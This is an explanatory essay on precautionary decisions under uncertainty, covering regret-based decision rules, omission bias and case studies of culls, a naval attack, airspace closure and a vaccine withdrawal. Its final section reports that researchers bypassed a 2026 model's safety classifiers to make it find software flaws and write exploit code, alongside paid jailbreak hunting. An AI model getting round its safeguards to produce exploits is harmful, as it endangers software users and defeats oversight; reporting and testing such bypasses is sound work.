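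With waiting back in the table, the town still acts at once under minimax regret, because waiting has a maximum regret of 200. But at a 10% chance of disaster, waiting costs 25 less on average than acting at once. It would leave the town 200 worse off one time in ten and save it 50 the other nine times. Minimax regret doesn't take these probabilities into account.

Extreme scenarios therefore strongly influence the choice. Suppose a precaution costs 500 and would save 800 in a disaster. Acting has a maximum regret of 500 and never acting has one of 300, so the town does nothing. If an adviser adds a disaster ten times as large, never acting has a maximum regret of 7,500 and the town acts, even if the larger disaster is almost impossible. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) finds the same weakness in a method that Britain used to decide how much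 electricity capacity to buy several years ahead. If the cost functions are convex, meaning each further step away from the ideal amount costs at least as much as the last, two extreme scenarios determine the answer and those in between have almost no effect.

### When an extra option changes the ranking

Herman Chernoff raised another objection in 1954. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the others.

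Suppose the town could also hold a festival on the threatened riverfront. The festival would earn 200 if no disaster came but cost 3,000 if one did, because of the crowds. At a 10% chance of disaster, its expected cost is 120, the highest of the four options. Its maximum regret is 2,750, so minimax regret rules it out too.

Considering the festival still changes the decision, even though the council has rejected it. If no disaster comes, the best result is now a gain of 200, which raises the regret from acting to 250 and the regret from waiting to 200. If the disaster comes, the regret from waiting is 200, as before. The maximum regret is therefore 250 for acting and 200 for waiting, so the town does not evacuate.

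Chernoff thought this a very serious fault. By the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage also called minimax rules ill-founded. The expected-cost rule does not have this fault, because an option's expected cost does not depend on the other options available.

Defenders have several replies. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that an option can change a minimax-regret choice only if it would be best in some situation. The festival can change the choice, because it would be best if no disaster came. But nobody can manipulate the choice by adding an option that is worse than another in every situation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes eight axioms, due to Jörg Stoye, that lead to minimax regret once this weaker condition replaces Chernoff's. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's work to characterise a version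 for people who make decisions as data arrive.

Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own intuition, and that what matters is whether breaking the axiom makes anyone worse off. When minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every situation and better in some. This is a weak test, because with only two options, acting and never acting both pass it. Amartya Sen argued more generally that judging such axioms requires knowing the context of the decision. The council might learn from a festival how much the riverfront is worth. But in the example it learns nothing about the disaster or how well an evacuation would work, so the reversal is hard to defend. Such reversals also give power to whoever draws up the list of options.

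### Regret as a feeling

The regret values in the table are calculated by subtraction, so someone who never felt remorse could still use them. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) confuses this calculated regret with the emotion when it objects that sparing decision-makers discomfort is no sound basis for a decision. Its other objection, that the method ignores how likely each scenario is, applies regardless of what anyone feels.

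In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, in which people anticipate the regret they would feel if another choice turned out better and will give up some money to avoid it. Unlike minimax regret, the theory uses probabilities. It usually assumes that doubling the size of a regret more than doubles how much it hurts.

If the pain of regret grows with the square of the loss, the town's regret of 50 from a false alarm counts as 2,500, and its regret of 750 from a miss counts as 562,500. Acting then causes less expected pain than not acting whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.44%, compared with the ordinary threshold of 6.25%. If the pain grew even faster, the threshold would fall further towards zero, and the rule would approach minimax regret, under which only the largest regret matters.

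Disproportionate regrets can also make preferences go round in a circle. Imagine three escape routes and three equally likely storms:

| Route | Hours in storm 1 | Hours in storm 2 | Hours in storm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each route takes two hours on average. Taking A instead of B risks one regret of two hours, while taking B instead of A risks two regrets of one hour. If large regrets hurt disproportionately, B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends the theory to choices among more than two options and shows that someone with these preferences would not get caught in an endless cycle of swaps or keep paying a trader for them until bankrupt. That makes the theory more coherent, but it doesn't show that officials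 should spend public money to protect their own feelings.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

So far a regret of 50 has counted the same whether it came from action or inaction. Most people feel differently because of omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action.

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. People were asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000, but most answered well below that. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that those who were reluctant to vaccinate accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, and that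 some accepted no risk at all.

Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012 reprint) reports that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when told that deaths from the vaccine fell within a risk group, even though the overall risk was unchanged and no test could show who belonged to the group. A risk group for death from the disease had no such effect in the experiments.

Anticipated regret seems to be part of the explanation. In Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper, 62 students compared two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels but could have made 10,000. One had kept the wrong shares and the other had switched to them. About 68% thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better, and 31% thought the one who had switched would. When both investors had instead made the better choice, 58% thought the one who had switched would feel happier. In another study, by Ritov and Baron,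 people accepted less risk from a vaccine if they expected to learn how the decision had turned out. Officials who order an evacuation nearly always find out whether the disaster came, so they have good reason to dread a false alarm.

The reluctance seen in these imaginary choices also appears in real ones. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers who showed omission bias tended to resist that vaccination. The magazine's readers are hardly typical parents, though, and a correlation does not show that the bias caused the resistance. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the research shows a bias towards omission. Parents who refuse a vaccine may simply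 distrust the official figures.

If regret over acting counted twice as much as regret over not acting, the town's threshold for acting would rise from 6.25% to about 11.8%, and its threshold for acting now rather than waiting for a perfect forecast would rise from 20% to 33%. The case against counting it double is that parents deciding on a flu vaccine want to keep their child alive, and a death from flu is as bad as a death from the vaccine. Officials may also fear that voters and courts will blame them more for harm they caused than for harm they failed to prevent, but that gives residents no reason to accept a greater danger.

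A better reason to hesitate before acting is that a precaution may kill different people from those it saves. Opponents of seeding hurricanes, which means scattering particles in the clouds to weaken the storm, argued that it would hurt different people even if it reduced the total harm. Ritov and Baron found much less reluctance to vaccinate when they said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. For people who think it wrong to sacrifice one person for another, reluctance to act on these grounds is a moral objection rather than a mistake. Another good reason to hesitate is that an untested precaution may do unforeseen harm, as the swine flu vaccine did. An official should include that possibility in C, and then has no reason to count it again as regret.

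Doubling the weight given to deaths from the swine flu vaccine would have raised the threshold probability for immediate vaccination from one in 300 to one in 150. The experts' lowest estimate in March, about one in 50, would still have exceeded it.

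## Destroying animals or property to prevent a forecast harm

Evacuees can go home early if a storm turns away, which saves the cost of staying away longer, but killing a herd or sinking a ship cannot be undone. Suppose the town in the running example could get the same protection by killing all its livestock, also at a cost of 50. The threshold for a single choice would not change, but the town would pay the whole 50 on the first day and could save none of it if the forecast improved. Destruction therefore gives up all the option value that an evacuation partly keeps. The owners who killed their pets in September 1939 were in this position.

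### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, 2001

Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. Governments traditionally control it by killing the animals on infected farms and any others known to have been exposed. Britain banned the movement of livestock three days after confirming its first case in February 2001, but the disease kept spreading. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) describes the early slaughter as slow and the agriculture ministry as unprepared. The government turned to a hastily assembled group of mathematical modellers.

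One of their models calculated the rate at which an infected farm would infect another by multiplying the first farm's infectiousness and the second's susceptibility, which both rose with herd size, by a factor that shrank with the distance between them. Neighbouring farms were therefore at high risk, and some might already have the virus without visible signs. Killing their animals quickly would remove hidden infections and leave the virus fewer farms to infect.

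From 22 March officials began killing sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. On 27 March they introduced the contiguous cull, which covered farms bordering infected ones anywhere in the country. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) reports that the disease infected 2,026 farms in seven months, and that officials culled animals on another 8,570 farms as a precaution. Later work suggests that perhaps only several per cent of those 8,570 farms had the virus.

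*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* puts the number of animals killed at over two million, while Kahn puts it at nearly six million. Kahn attributes all of these deaths to the contiguous cull, which must overstate its share, since officials also killed animals on infected farms and in the 3-kilometre cull. Tildesley and colleagues count a further 2.3 million animals killed for welfare reasons, many because the movement ban had stranded them. The epidemic cost farming, the food industry and tourism an estimated £6.5 billion.

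The modellers defend the contiguous cull by its effect on the total number of farms that lost animals, including those culled as a precaution. Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic many times under different policies, with the delays in slaughter that occurred in 2001:

| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms losing animals, average (95% range) | Average duration in days |
|---|---|---|
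| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull some, choosing those at lowest risk | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Cull some, chosen at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull all | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |

In this analysis, the real policy falls between the random and lowest-risk versions, because officials mostly killed sheep on small farms although cattle farms were more dangerous. On these figures, even a poorly targeted cull spared between 1,700 and 2,700 farms.

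Kitching and colleagues (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, object that unvalidated predictive models drove the culling policy in the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension*, argue that older methods, including the slaughter of infected herds, had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull, which targeted neighbouring farms, began.

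A simplified calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose 100 farms are infected and each will infect R others on average. If R is below 1, the epidemic dies out after infecting 100/(1 − R) farms in all. Suppose also that culling three neighbours of every infected farm prevents 30% of new infections. If R would otherwise be 0.95, 2,000 farms lose their animals without the neighbour cull. With it, R falls to 0.665 and about 1,200 farms lose their animals: 300 infected farms and 900 neighbours. If R would otherwise be 0.9, the totals are 1,000 without the cull and about 1,080 with it. The neighbour cull reduces the total only if R would otherwise be above about 0.91.

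So even if Mansley and colleagues are right that the epidemic was under control by 20 March, the cull may still have been worthwhile. "Under control" means that R was below 1, and the value of the cull depends on how far below. Nobody could have measured R precisely enough to tell in the middle of the epidemic.

Nobody can check afterwards what would have happened without the contiguous cull, because Britain had only one epidemic in 2001 and it included the cull. The real total of 10,598 farms falls within the range that Tildesley and colleagues simulated without a contiguous cull, so the outcome is consistent with the policy having achieved nothing. Comparing regions helps little. The control centre at Carlisle culled the fewest at-risk farms for each infected one and had by far the most infections, but staff dealing with 891 infected farms may have had less time to cull neighbouring farms.

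The remaining evidence comes from simulations, and people who distrust the models have no reason to accept a simulation of an epidemic that never happened. Matt Keeling, who led the work on the original model in 2001, also co-wrote the 2009 defence, which uses an adapted version of it. According to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*, the original captured the regional pattern well but identified only about 12% of the individual farms that became infected. Chance explains some of the misses, and a rule can work on average without picking out the right farms. *A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections* (2015) combines several models to compare the epidemic with and without the contiguous cull, but its method has to account for how much the result depends on the trust placed in each model beforehand.

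In the simulations without a contiguous cull, meeting the government's targets of killing infected herds within 24 hours and other at-risk animals within 48 would have reduced the number of farms losing animals to 11,894. The contiguous cull probably reduced losses by more than that. Tildesley and colleagues also cite earlier work in which well-targeted vaccination, together with the traditional slaughter, kept losses lowest. If farmers vaccinated, a contiguous cull would tend to increase the number of farms losing animals, because it would kill herds that the vaccine already protected.

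From 26 April officials exempted some cattle and rare breeds from slaughter, and vets could spare part of a farm. The rules could have exempted rare breeds from the first day, since a farmer can replace an ordinary ewe at market but not a breed whose last flocks are dead.

### Denmark's mink, 2020

Denmark had about 17 million farmed mink in 2020 and produced about 40% of the world's mink fur. In June, the virus that causes COVID-19 began spreading among mink farms. Mink caught it from people and passed it back, sometimes with new mutations.

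The government tried smaller measures first. *Preliminary report of an outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in mink and mink farmers* (Larsen, Fonager and colleagues, 2021) reports that officials culled the mink on the first three infected farms, then switched in July to isolating infected farms. Infections returned in mid-August. On 1 October ministers decided to cull the mink on every infected farm and every farm within 7.8 kilometres of one. The number of infected farms still rose from 41 to 207 in a month.

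On 2 November scientists at the Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's infectious disease institute, reported a variant called cluster 5 that had infected twelve people and mink on five farms in August and September. Early tests suggested that antibodies from recovered patients worked less well against it, so future vaccines might also work less well. According to later minutes, the institute's scientific director, Kåre Mølbak, told the fur industry that in the worst case Denmark could become a new Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Two days later Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that all the country's mink had to be killed.

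The first tests used plasma from only nine recovered patients. For the full study, *In vitro Characterization of Fitness and Convalescent Antibody Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2*, Lassaunière, Fonager and colleagues (2021) tested plasma from 44 patients to find the highest dilution that still blocked the virus. The median was 1 in 62 for an early strain and about 1 in 40 for cluster 5, a fall of 36%. The strength at least halved in thirteen samples, but only one fell by more than a factor of four, the study's threshold for resistance. They also cite a separate study in which antibodies from people given the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine were 3.4 times weaker against the variant's mutations. The laboratory evidence therefore supported a forecast that vaccines might protect people somewhat less well, but not that they would fail.

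Cluster 5 had probably disappeared by the time of the announcement. Medical Xpress' *Denmark says corona mink mutation 'most likely eradicated'* (2020) reported that on 19 November the government said Cluster 5 had most likely died out, since nobody had found a case in mink or people since 15 September. By then about two-thirds of the mink were dead, and the killing continued.

Larsen and colleagues had the genetic sequences of 190 infections in the North Denmark region from 5 to 18 October, and none was cluster 5. If cluster 5 had caused 2% of infections there, the chance of finding none in 190 would have been 0.98^190, or about 2%. Some of those results may not have been ready when ministers made the decision on 3 November, but someone could have told them how long ago the last known case was and how thoroughly scientists had looked.

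Infected farms would have been a risk even without cluster 5. Larsen and colleagues estimate that mink variants infected about 4,000 people. In mid-October these variants accounted for 53% of the sequenced human infections in North Denmark. Three to four million mink caught the virus, compared with fewer than 300,000 people, and each infection gave the virus another chance to mutate. After cluster 5, another mink variant appeared with six changes in the protein that most vaccines target. Isolation and local culls had already failed to stop the spread, largely because officials detected infected farms late. This wider risk was a much better reason for a large cull than cluster 5 was, and it remains so even though cluster 5 disappeared.

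The wider risk did not require ministers to decide everything in one evening, though. Minkkommissionen's *Granskningskommissionen om sagen om aflivning af mink* (2022), the report of the official inquiry, describes a "dormancy" plan that was one option in the papers for their meeting on 3 November. Infected farms and their neighbours would lose all their mink, while farmers elsewhere would take their pelts as usual and keep only their breeding animals. Ministers would return to the industry's future in the week of 16 November, which turned out to be the week the government declared cluster 5 probably extinct.

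Fur farmers kill most of their mink every November anyway, so the plan would mainly have saved the breeding stock from which the industry could recover. The Justice Ministry deleted a sentence from a draft warning that killing every breeding animal would be fatal to the industry. The top civil servant in the prime minister's office had requested the deletion because the wording seemed too emotional.

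The last papers for the meeting on Denmark's mink went out six minutes before it began, according to Folketinget's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), a Danish parliamentary committee report. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen recalled asking three or four times whether all the mink had to be killed. The health minister replied that the breeding animals could not be saved because there were more than three million of them. Although that was a good reason not to keep them all, it was not a reason to kill every one, and the papers had also mentioned keeping a very limited number under restrictions.

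Nobody at the meeting asked whether the government could legally order the cull. The law let officials kill mink on infected farms and within the 7.8-kilometre zones, but not on healthy farms elsewhere. The food ministry had written in September that killing the whole national herd would require a change in the law, and the point was also in the papers for a ministerial meeting on 1 October. Ministers nevertheless announced the cull as settled and promised farmers a bonus of 20 kroner per animal for killing their mink quickly, which the law did not authorise either. Farmers outside the zones started killing healthy animals after the announcement, according to a ministerial answer published by the Danish parliament. The public learned on 8 November that the government had no power to order these killings. The food minister resigned, and parliament passed the necessary law on 21 December, when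 almost all the mink were dead.

The inquiry called the announcement grossly misleading but accepted that Frederiksen had not known it was unlawful. Its terms of reference barred it from judging whether the cull was necessary for health reasons, so its criticism does not show the cull was a medical mistake. Frederiksen apologised to the farmers but stood by the decision, according to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022).

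Officials had earlier estimated that a national cull would cost up to 11 billion kroner, about £1.3 billion. By 2022 the projected compensation was between £1.8 billion and £2.2 billion, according to Nature World News (2022). Nordsøposten, a local news site, reported that 1,246 breeders had applied for compensation to close permanently and only 13 for compensation that would let them restart.

### The French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir, 1940

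When France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940, it still had one of the world's largest navies. The armistice required most French warships to assemble in port and disarm under German or Italian supervision. Germany promised not to use them in the war, and Admiral François Darlan, the head of the French navy, promised Britain that the Germans would never get them. He secretly ordered crews to sink their ships if anyone tried to take them. The British government feared that Germany would seize the fleet and use it to support an invasion of Britain or cut its sea routes.

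On 3 July a British force arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in French Algeria. Its commander, Vice-Admiral James Somerville, told the French they could join the British and keep fighting, sail to a British port with reduced crews, or take their ships to the French West Indies and disarm them there. Otherwise they had to sink the ships within six hours. London had also authorised Somerville to accept disarmament in the harbour if the French proposed it and it would put the ships out of action for at least a year.

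The French commander, Admiral Marcel Gensoul, left the West Indies option out of his first report to his superiors. Talks continued until late afternoon, when London learned that French reinforcements were on the way and told Somerville to settle matters quickly. The British then opened fire, and this attack and a second one three days later killed nearly 1,300 French sailors.

Somerville and other senior officers had argued against using force, but ministers overruled them. On the same day, Admiral Andrew Cunningham faced a French squadron in the British-controlled port of Alexandria, Egypt. After tense negotiations, he and its commander, Admiral René-Émile Godfroy, agreed that the French would unload their fuel and remove essential parts of their guns. Nobody died, and the ships joined the Allies in 1943. Negotiating slowly was riskier at Mers-el-Kébir because the French could leave more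 easily than at Alexandria.

The attack was also only partly effective. It sank the old battleship *Bretagne*, but of the two modern battleships in the harbour, the *Strasbourg* escaped to Toulon in southern France and the *Dunkerque* joined it there after repairs.

German troops tried to capture the fleet at Toulon on 27 November 1942, after the Allies landed in French North Africa. French crews sank more than seventy vessels, including both modern battleships. This is evidence about two parts of the British forecast. Germany did try to take the ships, as the British had feared, but the French kept their promise. If a German attempt was 50% likely and the French were 60% likely to fail to stop it, Germany had a 30% chance of getting the fleet. If the French were only 20% likely to fail, the chance was 10%.

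Toulon makes the lower figure more believable, but it does not show what would have happened in 1940. By late 1942 Germany had broken the armistice by occupying the rest of France, and a German victory looked much less certain. In July 1940, a French admiral might have expected Britain to surrender within weeks. Even after Toulon, the Germans took several small French warships intact at Bizerte in Tunisia. Defenders of the attack also argue that it convinced the United States that Britain would fight on. That benefit did not depend on the forecast, but ministers would have to weigh it against the lives of sailors who had been allies two weeks earlier.

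### Checks before destruction

A partial measure should come first if it can achieve most of the full measure's benefit. Suppose the town can cull its livestock in two steps. Killing the animals nearest the outbreak costs 10 and prevents 50% of the loss of 1,000, while killing the rest costs 40 and prevents another 30%. The first step is worthwhile at any probability above 10/500, or 2%, but the second only above 40/300, or about 13%. At a probability of 10%, the town should therefore take only the first step. An official who presents the whole cull as a single proposal hides this, because the whole cull passes the usual test at any probability above 50/800, or 6.25%.

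The figures for the second step have to reflect how well the first has worked. In Denmark, the zones, a partial measure, had failed for a month, which made a larger cull easier to justify. Ministers still needed an estimate of the added benefit of killing healthy herds far from any infected farm.

Even when the second step is justified, officials can often keep a few isolated herds, small enough to guard but large enough to rebuild from. Suppose keeping a small breeding stock adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a loss of 1,000. That raises the expected loss by 5, so the town should keep the stock if being able to rebuild is worth more than 5. But live animals may not be enough to save an industry. A fur trade also needs skilled farmers, feed suppliers and buyers, and the 13 Danish breeders who applied to restart could hardly sustain all of these on their own. Some breeders might have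 chosen differently if they had still had animals.

Independent reviewers should see the forecast before anyone acts on it, and they should be asked to consider alternatives as well as the risk. The Danish institute's assessment of 3 November covered only the risk of continuing to farm mink, because the ministry had not asked for solutions. It could not show that killing every breeding animal was better than keeping a few. Reviewers who had not built the forecast could have asked when cluster 5 was last detected, or how far below 1 the reproduction number for foot-and-mouth already was.

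A review takes time, and delay during an epidemic means more deaths among people or livestock. If infected farms double every two weeks, waiting two days increases their number by about 10%. That may be acceptable for the sake of checking a decision about millions of animals, particularly if officials keep culling animals on infected farms in the meantime. At Mers-el-Kébir, reinforcements were approaching, and even a two-day delay might have left the British unable to act. But ministers had already heard their own officers' objections, so they did not need more time to consider them.

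Legal authority matters most when a court or parliament cannot undo the harm later. Denmark could pay the farmers and pass a law in December, but it could not restore the herds they had bred. If the government had asked for the power beforehand, it would have had to explain publicly why it needed to kill healthy animals, and opponents could have pressed it to spare some of them. If passing a law is likely to take too long in the next epidemic, parliament can grant emergency powers in advance, under stated conditions. But legal authority does not make a forecast more accurate, and the British cabinet had all the authority it needed to open fire on the French.

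## Shutting down a service or withdrawing a product, and restarting it

Grounding an airliner or withdrawing a vaccine can be hard to reverse, even though it looks far less drastic than killing a herd. The airliner can fly again and the vaccine can go back on sale only after someone decides that the danger has passed, which is difficult if nobody has said what evidence would count. By the time someone decides, the customers may have gone elsewhere.

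Suppose a business loses 1 for every day without a service it relies on, and can move to a rival for a one-time payment of 10. The stoppage is equally likely to last 6 days or 20. If the business knew how long it would last, it would wait out a short stoppage and switch at the start of a long one, at an average cost of 8. If it doesn't know, switching at once costs 10, waiting to the end costs 13 on average, and waiting six days before switching costs 11 on average, so it switches on the first day. Not knowing when the service will return costs the business 2 on average, and the supplier loses a customer even if the stoppage lasts only 6 days.

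A restart rule is the condition under which a stopped activity may resume. It reduces uncertainty about the restart, and works best if officials set it by the time they order the stop.

### European airspace, April 2010

Eyjafjallajökull, an ice-covered volcano in southern Iceland, began erupting violently on 14 April 2010. Meltwater shattered the magma into very fine ash, which the wind carried towards Europe. From 15 April, national authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights, disrupting about ten million passengers. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, estimated that they lost $1.7 billion in revenue.

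The authorities were following international guidance that aircraft should avoid all volcanic ash. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and then harden on the turbine, restricting the airflow. A British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines in ash over Indonesia in 1982, as did a KLM jumbo over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed safely.

Airlines can avoid all ash at little cost where aircraft can fly around a plume, but in 2010 the forecast cloud covered many of Europe's busiest airports. Engine makers had never agreed on a concentration that was safe to fly through, so the guidance required closure wherever ash was forecast and allowed flights to resume only when the ash had gone. The volcano's previous eruption, in the 1820s, had lasted more than a year.

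The lost revenue was roughly $16,000 per cancelled flight. Suppose a crash would cost $800 million, counting 150 lives at $5 million each and $50 million for the aircraft. Cancelling a flight is then worthwhile if its risk of crashing is above about one in 50,000, and the closure as a whole was worthwhile if it prevented about two crashes. Including stranded passengers' losses would raise the threshold. One in 50,000 is far above the normal risk for an airline flight, but low enough that a regulator with no data on ash could not rule it out.

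On 20 April Britain's Civil Aviation Authority replaced the zero limit with one of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and required extra checks above 0.2 milligrams. In May it allowed short flights in up to 4 milligrams for aircraft whose manufacturers agreed. Iceland's volcano was still erupting, although less violently, when the airports reopened under the new limit. Regulators could have agreed a limit years earlier if manufacturers had done the necessary work.

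Airlines had pressed for the change after flying test aircraft without finding damage. Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even if 7% of flights through the ash would have ended in engine failure, forty test flights in a row would have had about a 5% chance of avoiding one. Crews can also miss damage. In 2000 a NASA research aircraft crossed a thin ash cloud from another Icelandic volcano, Hekla. Its crew noticed no change in the engines, but engineers later found damage in all four.

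Later research supported the initial decision to stop flights. Sigurður Gislason and colleagues (2011) compared dry ash collected in Iceland during the first explosive days with ash from later in the eruption. The early particles were unusually fine, hard and sharp, and stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. Finland's air force also found melted ash in the engines of fighter jets that had flown on 15 April.

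The danger to an aircraft depends on the amount of ash as well as its abrasiveness, and the samples from Iceland could not show how much had reached London or Frankfurt. Ulrich Schumann and colleagues (2011) flew a German research aircraft through the cloud, starting on 19 April. It spent a few minutes in ash at about 0.8 milligrams per cubic metre and an hour at about 0.2 without engine damage. Those levels are below the new limit, but the flights began after the first ash had passed. Together, the two studies suggest that the closure on 15 April was sensible but could have ended some days earlier.

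Another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, and airlines cancelled about 900 flights over three days. The ash concentration limits were only part of the reason for the smaller disruption, since this eruption was also shorter than the earlier one and produced coarser ash. But this time airlines and passengers knew what would allow flights to resume.

### RotaShield, 1999

RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. American regulators approved it in August 1998. In trials, some infants had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside the next part and blocks it. There were five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 given a placebo, a difference small enough that chance could easily explain it.

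By early July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of the condition after vaccination. On 16 July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised them to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. A short suspension did little harm to American children, because rotavirus is mainly a winter disease in the United States. In October, after further studies pointed to a real risk, the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

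Trudy Murphy and colleagues (2001) compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. They found that the condition was more than twenty times as likely as usual between three and fourteen days after the first dose of the vaccine. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and experts later settled on about one in 10,000. The vaccine did harm some children, then, though less often than the first studies suggested.

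A smaller measure than withdrawal, giving the first dose before 90 days of age, might have removed much of the risk. Lone Simonsen and colleagues (2005) found that infants who were at least 90 days old at their first dose accounted for 80% of the cases but only 38% of first doses. If the overall risk was one in 10,000, the risk for younger infants was about one in 31,000. Part of the difference arises because intussusception is more common at the older age anyway. Giving the first dose early would still have reduced the number of cases, but nobody had this analysis in 1999.

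If all of the roughly four million infants born in the United States each year had received the vaccine, a risk of one in 10,000 would have meant 400 extra cases. If treatment failed in 1% of those cases, four infants would have died. Rotavirus killed between 20 and 60 American children a year and put tens of thousands in hospital, so even in the United States the vaccine would probably have prevented more deaths than it caused. But American parents had access to good hospitals, and health officials had to protect public trust in other vaccines.

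The decision mattered much more to poorer countries. Umesh Parashar and colleagues (2003) estimated that rotavirus killed 440,000 children a year, mostly in poor countries. That was about one child in 293 by the age of five, or 3,400 in every million. If a vaccine prevented half of those deaths, giving it to a million infants would save about 1,700 of them and cause about 100 cases of intussusception. Even if every case were fatal, the vaccine would save about 17 children for each one it killed.

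The American withdrawal of RotaShield in practice kept the vaccine from poorer countries too, although no international body ordered them to do without it. Their health ministers would have had to defend giving children a vaccine that the United States had rejected, and the manufacturer had stopped selling it. A World Health Organization meeting in 2000 considered whether countries with many rotavirus deaths could still use it, but no large programme followed.

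Two new vaccines reached the market between 2004 and 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. Later monitoring found that these vaccines also cause intussusception, though rarely, and health authorities kept recommending them. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children at risk in the meantime and prevented half of their deaths, it would have saved about 22,000 lives a year. That estimate may be optimistic, because poor countries usually wait years for a new vaccine even without a withdrawal. But the 1999 decision did not specify how small a risk would be acceptable, or for which children, so RotaShield had no defined conditions for returning to use.

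### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released two versions of the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations that wanted to defend their systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

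Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

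Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a narrower bypass. It made Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

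Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected.

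The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including US residents and its own employees, use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all of them by about 10 p.m.

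The order seems to have been meant to shut the model down worldwide. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Officials acted partly because they considered Mythos more dangerous than any other model on the market, so a gap in Fable's safeguards worried them more than the same gap in a weaker model. Trust had also broken down. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had obtained approval to give 111 organisations access to Mythos and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch.

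David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, blamed Anthropic's response to the bypass. He said the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause in access would have prevented the order. Mowshowitz thought the technical case for the order was nonsense, but he also believed Anthropic should have taken Fable down voluntarily while it argued. A voluntary pause could have spared Mythos and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order.

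### What it took to restart the models

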